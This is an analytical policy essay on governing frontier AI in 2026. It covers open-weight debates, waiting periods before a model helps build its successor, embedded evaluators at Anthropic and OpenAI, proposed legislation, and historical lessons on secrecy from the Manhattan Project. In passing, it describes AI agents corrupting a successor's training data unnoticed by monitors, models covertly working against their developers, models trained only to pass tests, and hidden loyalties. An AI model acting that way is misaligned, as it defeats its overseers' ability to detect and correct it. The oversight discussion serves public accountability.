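Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is software security. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that find vulnerabilities on a scale no human can match. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Attackers can use these tools too, but defenders have gained more from them because they have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough, with 15-year-olds taking down major shopping sites and search engines. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies at real risk, and want governments to pay for AI-assisted security tests and rewards for people who report flaws.

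In biology, some supporters of wide access would put defences at the steps after a model gives advice, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Governments can improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders and track dangerous materials. They can also ask trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these protections. These measures would also help against attackers who did not use AI.

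A president can restrict a few companies with one order, but resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and local authorities to fix their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan say the US government is bad at this kind of work. If it doesn't improve, powerful models could spread before the defences are ready.

One way to reduce that danger is to give defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a limited "defender's window" before advanced offensive cyber capabilities become widely available. Kapoor and Narayanan say that well-designed voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time, but they object to delay as a substitute for building defences.

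### Open weights

The most organised demand for wide access in 2026 came from industry. On 24 July, 25 organisations including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). OpenAI signed almost immediately afterwards, and by 26 July Google had joined too, but Anthropic and Amazon had not (IT之家, *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家*, 2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026).

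Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarises the signatories' case for open-weight models. They argue that organisations that run a model themselves keep control of their data, can adapt the model to their needs, and do not depend on one provider. Competition lowers prices and spreads the economic gains. Defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and many independent researchers can find and fix flaws that one company would miss. The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They concede that released weights cannot be recalled and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they do not think this justifies a ban.

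Open weights let independent researchers run any test they like on a model without the developer's permission. This is an advantage, but the researchers still may not find a well-hidden loyalty. Forethought therefore wants auditors to see the training data and code too, though developers of open-weight models often publish neither.

Many signatories also stand to profit. In *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) notes that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models. In March, Nvidia announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight AI. Free models help Meta undercut rivals that charge for theirs, and start-ups that cannot afford to train a large model need somebody else's. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, argued instead that open source prevents power from becoming concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic,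 which did not sign at first, also had a financial interest, as they were preparing to sell shares to the public at prices that depended on customers continuing to pay for closed models.

The letter asks the government not to restrict open weights prematurely. It does not oblige anyone to release them, so a company can sign it and keep its best models closed. In *An open letter to Dario*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) proposes a much stronger rule, a law that would require a company to publish the weights of any model it offers to the public. He argues that this would slow AI development, presumably because companies would earn less from each model if anyone could run it. But Gold exempts internal models, so a company would have a strong reason to avoid the law by keeping its best model to itself.

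### Ninety days of public use

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel worries about those internal models. He does not ask for open weights, but in December 2026 he proposed amending Amodei's waiting period so that a company could not use a new model to help build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January 2027 and spends two months preparing it for release. Under a 90-day wait that began when training ended, the company could start using the model to build its next one on 1 April. Under Patel's rule, the wait would begin with the release on 1 March and end on 30 May. If the company never released the model, it could never use it to build the next one.

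The company could decide when to release a model, and Patel wants it to take the time to build safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks. He would even let the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to speed up their own work while American companies waited. But the rule would give companies a new reason to rush those safeguards, since each extra week spent on them would delay the next model by a week.

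Patel hopes the rule would let developers learn from problems that appear in public use, and show the public and governments how capable AI has become. He also wants it to reduce racing and keep the leading company from becoming far more powerful than everyone else. He expects the gap between internal and public models to widen without such a rule. Releasing a model takes work that doesn't advance research, such as building filters, designing products and training the model to make slides. If new models start to replace office workers, each release may also provoke a political reaction that a company could avoid by keeping the model private.

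Developers may also be gaining less from releasing their models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked investor letter from Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's investment fund. The letter estimated that Anthropic itself accounted for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10 per cent in the first half of the year, and that more than 70 per cent of Anthropic's computing power went to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. A company that uses most of its computing power internally has less to lose by withholding its best model from customers.

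The obvious objection to wide access is that some models are too dangerous to release. Many Anthropic and OpenAI employees believe this, according to an Axios report described in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026). A determined user might get past the safeguards and get help making a bioweapon. Patel replies that if the safeguards are that weak, letting the model build its successor is even more dangerous. He compares a company that does this while withholding the model from the public to a pit bull owner who thinks the dog is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. Monitors that miss a user designing a weapon could also miss a group of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data.

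This reply works well against a company that does not trust its own model, but it is weaker when the company trusts the model and distrusts the public. A model that obeys any order would be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist, yet it might cause no trouble among vetted researchers. Patel says that any problem a developer must solve before public release is also one it must solve before recursive self-improvement, but this is not obviously true of stopping malicious customers. Forethought's argument about coups is a better answer here, because a model that obeys any order is also dangerous in the hands of the company's own leaders.

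AdamYedidia, who found the proposal persuasive overall, doubts that 90 days without incident would be strong evidence that a model was safe to use in developing its successor. The doubt is reasonable, especially if the public version refuses to do AI research, because users would never see how the model behaves at the work that matters most. The rule would also be hard to enforce. Unless the law defined public access carefully, a company could release a model at a price hardly anyone would pay, and only someone who could monitor the company's internal computers could tell whether it had started using the model early.

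## The case for a few companies under outside inspection

Patel's rule would require giving outsiders access to a developer's internal computers, which would also let them check many of the developer's other promises. People who would leave frontier AI to a few companies base their plan on that kind of access. They want enough developers to prevent a monopoly but few enough for outsiders to watch closely.

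Qualified inspectors are scarce. The evaluation group METR has six people working inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, is placing six at OpenAI. A country might find enough inspectors for five companies but is unlikely to find enough for a hundred. Inspectors who know several companies can also notice when one skips a test the others run, while inspectors at a single national project would have nothing to compare it with.

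A government can also stop one company out of five with less disruption, because the others would carry on and customers could switch to them. It would hesitate much longer before stopping its only project, especially if it owned the project and had promised voters results.

Inspection would also help enforce a rule that slowed all American developers together, without merging them. The rule would fail if the companies could hide what they were doing, because the public would then face several closed programmes instead of one.

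### Amodei's plan for Congress

Amodei, the best-known advocate of this approach, runs one of the companies it would cover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that when many groups can build powerful AI, the danger depends largely on how they build it. He wants developers to slow down, but he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

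He outlines a federal law with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole. The government could block training it judged too risky. This would go well beyond the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

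The speed limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which Patel would start at a model's release. Amodei's version applies to much stronger models. Suppose a company takes six months to develop each model with the help of the one before. A 90-day wait would cut its pace from two models a year to about four every three years. If AI then shortened development to one month, the company could produce twelve models a year without the wait but only three with it. The wait therefore matters most if recursive self-improvement becomes very fast, the case Amodei worries about.

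The company could keep working with its older models during the wait. The rule's effect would also depend on what counts as "much stronger", since a company might avoid the rule by taking many small steps. Parekh reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, which in the example above would still allow about eight generations a year. The voluntary version is probably so much shorter because rivals have no such limit.

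Amodei also thinks competition can spread good practice without a law, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible policy made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that policy. The companies' treatment of evaluators gives some evidence for and against this idea. In September, Anthropic promised to give evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, then promised the same, but OpenAI has so far offered considerably less.

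### What METR sees at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company doesn't publish all its safety evidence. Some of it would help malicious users, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read this material and tell the public what they conclude.

Six METR staff have Anthropic hardware and office space. They can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

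METR had worked under weaker terms before. When it reviewed how Anthropic assessed the risk of misaligned models, its staff saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions.

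Fuller access produced more disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Part of the disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its public report in August, the company put the effect at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The numbers hardly differ, but readers of the public report alone would not have known how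 unsure the company was.

The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but it points to a drawback of having several companies, since each has a commercial motive to hide the evidence that would show the public how fast AI is advancing. A regulator that received the full report could reduce this problem, though the public would then have to trust the regulator.

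Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks it is too early to talk about "auditing" AI companies. An accountant checks a company's books against agreed rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on the tests only because it was trained to. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that researchers cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. This is a good reason not to treat METR's conclusions as a safety certificate, but a weaker reason to do without evaluators, who can at least describe what the public is missing.

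### What the evaluators see at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
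| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success), and the systems that monitor models | METR chooses its priorities within the selected run and agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings public |

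Depending on the task, assessors may see training data, source code, monitoring records and partly trained models. They can also talk to OpenAI's researchers, but what they learn from those conversations is harder to publish. Under a rule quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

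OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to delay publication and to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. It may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research considers the right to explain these conditions an essential part of the agreement.

Apollo used that right in early December, when its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Outside researchers warned that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

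Even as OpenAI describes it, the pilot is narrower than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) made the same comparison before the dispute with Apollo became public. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilot, because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible. He is less sure about Goodfire's role, which looks to him more like contract work. Both judgements seem fair. Competition led OpenAI to admit evaluators, but not to give them the access it had promised.

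### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside employees at some banks. In the United States, government examiners work full-time at the largest banks. The law requires a bank to show them its records, and their agencies can fine it, restrict its business or remove its managers. METR and Apollo have no comparable powers. They can publish their findings, which bank examiners generally can't, so they rely on publicity to pressure the company.

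Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison is misleading because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its authority, and METR's staff are too close to the people they inspect. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which include no publication veto and so answer part of his complaint. His point about authority still holds, since evaluators who find a serious danger cannot order Anthropic to act on it.

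Who pays the inspectors also matters. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they inspect or depend on it. It has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm that earns money by helping businesses use AI and so has some interest in AI's reputation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund evaluators, what they should see or how they should report. Compulsory fees from banks fund many bank supervisors, and a similar levy on AI companies could pay for inspectors whom no company could dismiss.

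Examiners with the legal power to force changes do not always use it in time. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. Examiners had seen many of the weaknesses but had not forced the managers to fix them quickly enough. AI inspectors might have less time to act, and they would understand the technology less well than bankers understand interest rates.

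### What the SAFE AI Act would add

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would move AI inspection closer to the banking model. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so a company could not end an inspection by ending a contract. It would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

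The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give companies a reason to look for dangers the inspectors had missed. Liability would work better for ordinary accidents than for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for damage far greater than its worth.

Two features could weaken the Act. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for companies to train several more generations of models. And the Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, so the regulator might face the same conflict as the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

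### Who gets a dangerous model

Inspectors can report what a model can do, but someone still has to decide who may use it. Anthropic made that decision alone in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through a scheme called Project Glasswing.

Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation were among the first partners. According to its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, and wanted the people responsible for widely used software to fix it first. The company said Mythos had already found thousands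 of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system.

The scheme has been better at finding flaws than at getting them fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent were fixed. The British AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If they follow Mythos with the same lag, the head start would have ended between August and November. Restricting access gave defenders some time, but many maintainers apparently could not write fixes fast enough.

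Critics complain that a private company decided who could defend themselves. Anthropic chose mostly large American organisations, including Amazon and Google, which invest in it and supply its computing power. A foreign bank or a small water company had no right to apply and nobody to appeal to. Such organisations could still benefit indirectly, because a repair to Linux or Windows protects everyone who installs the update, but those that wrote their own software needed the model itself.

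Any decision Anthropic made about access to Mythos, including releasing it to everyone, would have been a private one. Given what the model could do, giving access first to the maintainers of common software was reasonable. The complaint is more persuasive as an argument for public rules on the next such model. A law could set criteria for access and let excluded organisations appeal to a regulator. But the government would not be neutral in deciding who gets access either, since its intelligence agencies use unrepaired software flaws for spying.

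### Rules that only the large companies had read

The White House has written a voluntary framework for reviewing certain powerful models before release. It finished the framework by 1 August 2026 and showed it to selected technology companies, but had not published it by 9 September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were generally absent from those conversations. More than 25 organisations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework.

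They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. A company that has read the framework can prepare its tests and paperwork while it trains a model, but one that hasn't may discover late that the reviewers want evidence it never collected. Ignoring a voluntary framework would be legal, but customers and government buyers may still prefer a model that has passed the review.

Some of the contents of a model review should arguably stay secret. Developers who knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass them, and details of dangerous capabilities might help attackers. These risks don't justify hiding who reviews a model, how long the review takes or how a company can contest the result. Publishing that information would do little harm to security and would let outsiders judge whether the reviewers treat companies equally.

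### Regulatory capture

The unpublished framework is a small example of the danger of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator to serve the industry's interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase about Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks who stands to benefit most from his rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of those rules outside Anthropic as chilly.

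The suspicion has some basis. A large company can spread the cost of audits and lawyers over billions of dollars in sales, which a new competitor can't do. The companies also employ many of the people who understand the technology well enough to write the rules. Amodei also wants strict limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors regardless of their safety practices.

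His defenders can reply that the effect depends on which rule Congress adopts. If the law covers only frontier developers, start-ups that build on existing models avoid most of the cost, and anyone able to pay for a frontier training run can pay for an audit. The speed limit would probably hurt the leader most, because the company with the best model loses most by leaving it idle. A compulsory licence for every open-weight release would be far more suspicious, since it could remove cheap competitors to the companies that asked for it.

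Having few companies makes regulatory capture easier in one respect, because five firms can agree on a lobbying position more readily than five hundred. So far, the AI companies have agreed on little. Anthropic and Nvidia have opposed each other all year over China and open-source AI, and OpenAI signed the July letter in favour of open weights while Anthropic did not. Legislators can use these disputes to learn what each company would rather not tell them, provided they also hear from people who don't work for any of the companies.

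## Did secrecy keep dangerous knowledge contained?

A single AI project would have to keep its knowledge from rivals long enough to use its lead. Companies under inspection would need some secrecy too, because an inspector can't hold back a model that others have already copied. The Manhattan Project is the best available test of how well a small group can keep a secret. It had wartime censorship, armed guards and a laboratory in the New Mexico desert. Yet by October 1945, three months after the first test explosion, the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the bomb.

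### What Soviet agents obtained

The earliest important theft of atomic secrets took place in Britain, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). In July 1941 Britain's MAUD committee reported that a uranium bomb was practical, and in September John Cairncross, private secretary to a minister, sent Moscow a summary. The head of the American programme had received the report but filed it away without showing it to his scientists, so Soviet officials may have read the findings slightly before the Americans who would build the bomb.

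More valuable information arrived in March 1943, probably from Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme. Soviet physicists had concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they could not make. They had only considered mixing the uranium evenly with the material that slows the neutrons. When they heard that the Americans and British were working on reactors with ordinary uranium, they almost immediately found that it would work if arranged as separate lumps in a lattice. They also learned that such a reactor makes plutonium, which can fuel a bomb and is much easier to purify than the rare form of uranium.

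A plutonium bomb needs implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze the metal from all sides at once. Moscow knew of the idea by March 1945. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, supplied details of the explosives in September, and Fuchs, who had moved there in 1944, provided a very detailed account of the bomb in October. One Soviet estimate after the war put the total intelligence obtained at 10,000 typewritten pages.

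The project's security officers read mail and listened to telephone calls but caught no spy at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). Fuchs did not confess until 1950, and historians did not publicly identify a fourth Los Alamos spy, the technician Oscar Seborer, until 2019.

Compartmentalisation did limit some of the damage. The Los Alamos historian Alan Carr argues in *Oscar Seborer* (2020) that Seborer, who worked on the circuits that fired the detonators, would have struggled to get documents from other divisions. The rules kept technicians from seeing the whole design, but some people had to see it to do their jobs. One of them was the spy Fuchs, who attended meetings across the laboratory as a member of the scientific staff and had earlier helped to design a uranium enrichment plant.

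### How much time the spies saved

According to Ord, historians often estimate that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. The two-year figure comes from the historian Richard Rhodes and is based mainly on spies telling the Soviets about plutonium, which they would otherwise have learned about in August 1945. If these estimates are right, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six.

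Wellerstein thinks the saving from spying is very hard to quantify. The Soviets did not entirely trust the stolen papers, and they repeated all the work themselves. Their own secrecy also hindered them. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, could not tell his colleagues about the spying, so he steered them by suggesting promising lines of research in meetings and seminars (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995, describing David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*). Soviet leaders felt no urgency even when the Americans were about to test a bomb. One KGB officer attributed this to Beria's doubts.

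### What rivals learned from the secrecy itself

During the war, Soviet scientists noticed that prominent physicists and chemists had stopped publishing in American journals, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided revealing this. They could have let their scientists publish harmless papers as cover, but that would have taken time from the people they most needed.

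The US government published the Smyth Report, its official account of the Manhattan Project, on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, knew that his scientists would soon disperse and wanted a clear line between what they could discuss and what could send them to prison. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel, officials judged that they could not keep the basic science or the outlines of the big plants secret. The report therefore described reactors and uranium enrichment but left out implosion.

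A sentence in the first printing, of about 1,000 copies, disclosed that "poisoning" had almost prevented the big plutonium reactors at Hanford from running. In poisoning, by-products of fission build up in a reactor and absorb the neutrons that keep it going. Officials soon regretted the disclosure and cut the sentence from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September. In 1948, the American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed that the Russian translation, which otherwise followed the Princeton text, contained the missing sentence word for word.

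Ord concludes that the Soviets compared the two versions and that the cut alerted them to the problem. The translation shows that somebody read the report closely, but the British edition of 1945 had kept the sentence, so the cut may not have been what drew attention to it.

Hiroshima revealed a more important secret, that a bomb could be built at all. Until then, a government had to risk an enormous sum on a weapon that might be decades away. Ord compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. Bidding is much less risky once a government knows that a large enough bid will win. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, after learning that other countries were working on a bomb, and again immediately after Hiroshima.

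Many scientists argued in the late 1940s that this had been the only real secret, because physicists anywhere can discover the same laws of nature. According to Wellerstein, a well-informed general like Groves would have replied that much of bomb-making is industrial know-how, which is slow and expensive to reinvent, so secrecy can be worthwhile even if it only delays a rival and raises its costs. The two sides were judging secrecy by different standards, since it could delay rivals without preserving a permanent monopoly.

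### Where containment seemed to work

Germany and Japan apparently learned very little about the American project. This is weak evidence that secrecy worked, because Wellerstein attributes their ignorance largely to their poor intelligence work in the United States. They missed several high-profile leaks.

The Germans also missed information that was in print. German physicists wrongly measured how well graphite slows neutrons and rejected it for reactors, which left them dependent on scarce heavy water from Norway. In the United States, the physicist Leo Szilard had persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish results that might have corrected the mistake. But Soviet scientists published a correct assessment of graphite in an American journal in 1940, which the Germans evidently overlooked, so the case is not a clear success for secrecy. Germany also never funded a full bomb programme, although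 fear of one had driven the American effort.

Industrial limits were a much stronger barrier than secrecy. The historian Michael Gordin argues in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet heavy industry delayed the Soviet bomb most. A trust under Groves controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. In 1943 the Soviets had only a couple of tonnes, and a graphite reactor needed about 50. According to Kurchatov, the uranium they seized in Germany at the end of the war brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. That is about the same as the lower estimate of the time saved by all Soviet spying.

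The dates at which five states obtained nuclear weapons, taken from Ord, also suggest that knowledge was only part of the problem.

| State | First fission bomb | Years after the United States | First fusion bomb | Years after the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
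| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

The Soviet fusion test of 1953 got most of its power from fission, and the first true Soviet fusion bomb came two years later.

British scientists had done much of the early theory and had worked at Los Alamos, so they had little need to steal the design. Britain still took three years longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb. Stalin could impose the cost on an impoverished population and strip factories from eastern Europe, which no British government could do.

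The industrial barrier also fell over time. American wartime engineers tried to enrich uranium in centrifuges but gave up. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and the new machines were about 50 times more efficient than other methods. Stolen designs are worth more when the equipment they describe is cheaper to build, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network later sold centrifuges.

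Groves knew more than almost anyone about the American project, but he badly overestimated how long its lead would last. He told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. In September 1948 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet test was mid-1953. The test took place on 29 August 1949. Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves was confident because he knew about his uranium monopoly, and he seems to have ignored Soviet spying.

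The Americans also had no agents in the Soviet Union to correct him. The Soviet programme was not especially well hidden from its neighbours. When the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost on his way to its Moscow laboratory, a child told him it was over the fence, "where they're making the atomic bomb" (quoted by Ord).

### Two months to two years

Ord infers that an AI project with security as good as Los Alamos's would still leak its key ideas about two months to two years after each breakthrough. He concludes that developers can't put off safety research until they are close to very powerful AI, because rivals would be too close behind for them to stop and do it then.

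The range fits the bomb's history reasonably well. The MAUD summary took two months to reach Moscow, and news of plutonium took about two years after American chemists isolated it. But these are only a few leaks, all to one unusually capable intelligence service. The Soviet Union was also an American ally at the time, and its recruiters could appeal to communists in British and American universities. The recruiters found that talking about the good of the world worked better than offering money. Ord accepts that these conditions were unusual, but thinks a belief in open technology could motivate leakers in a similar way.

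His estimate also concerns ideas, which take time to put into practice. The Soviets carried out their first nuclear test six years after learning about plutonium, but someone who stole a finished AI model would have no comparable wait.

### Stealing the weights

The RAND study on securing AI model weights sets out five security levels. The lowest should stop amateur hackers, and the highest should stop the most capable state groups, which may employ more than 1,000 people. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) describes what such a group might try. Its hackers could attack the network while its recruiters approached employees. Other specialists could tamper with hardware before delivery or study the building's power use for clues to the model inside.

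A developer could keep the weights in a guarded building with no outside connection, but then it could not sell the model online. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told Tschirhart and Stockton that nobody has a reliable way to stop attackers from extracting the weights of an AI system connected to the internet. Researchers have already recovered part of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

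In one respect, model weights should be easier to protect than the bomb was. Fuchs had to understand the bomb's design to do his job, so he could carry it out of the laboratory in his head. Nobody can memorise billions of numbers, and most AI researchers can do their work without direct access to the full weights, according to Nevo. The strictest rules would therefore apply to small groups. This helps people who want to concentrate access to AI, but it protects only the weights, and the best-documented losses of 2025 and 2026 did not require a copy of them.

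### Copying through the front door

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The copy is approximate, and making it still requires chips and a base model to start from. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about competitors who distil a company's models without permission.

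In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could pass for ordinary heavy use. Anthropic warned that models trained on such exchanges are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards against helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks.

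In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies and described distillation as the core of these companies' AI development strategy. The agencies said that the companies had hidden their requests behind resellers and "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of this. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot, which makes the leading open-weight model, of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

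American companies can close suspicious accounts, but a competitor can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers these purchases much harder to stop. He also reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

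The accusations come from the companies' competitors and a rival government, but they are specific enough to take seriously. Nobody has shown how much distillation contributed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic, which by then had named seven laboratories, measured its role in China's AI sector as a whole. Chinese companies also have capable researchers, as the Soviet Union did.

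### People who change jobs

Researchers take what they know with them when they leave, and they can legally use most of it. California, where several leading AI companies are based, does not enforce agreements that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Departing researchers are not allowed to take documents, but they still remember which experiments failed.

Some employees take documents. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies.

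Los Alamos limited such losses by isolating its staff and their families, but that would be hard to repeat. Dean Ball, a policy researcher whom Tschirhart and Stockton interviewed, expected top engineers to join a start-up if the government told them to live in rural North Dakota. Background checks could exclude many others, since by some counts nearly half of the best AI researchers come from China. A single national project would leave American researchers with fewer competing projects to join at home, but it might lead some to work abroad.

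### How long AI leads last

DeepSeek's R1 is a useful test of Ord's range. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. It hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to keep competitors from copying it. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which reasons in a similar way, on 20 January 2025. Raschka puts R1's lag at 130 days, the time between the two releases.

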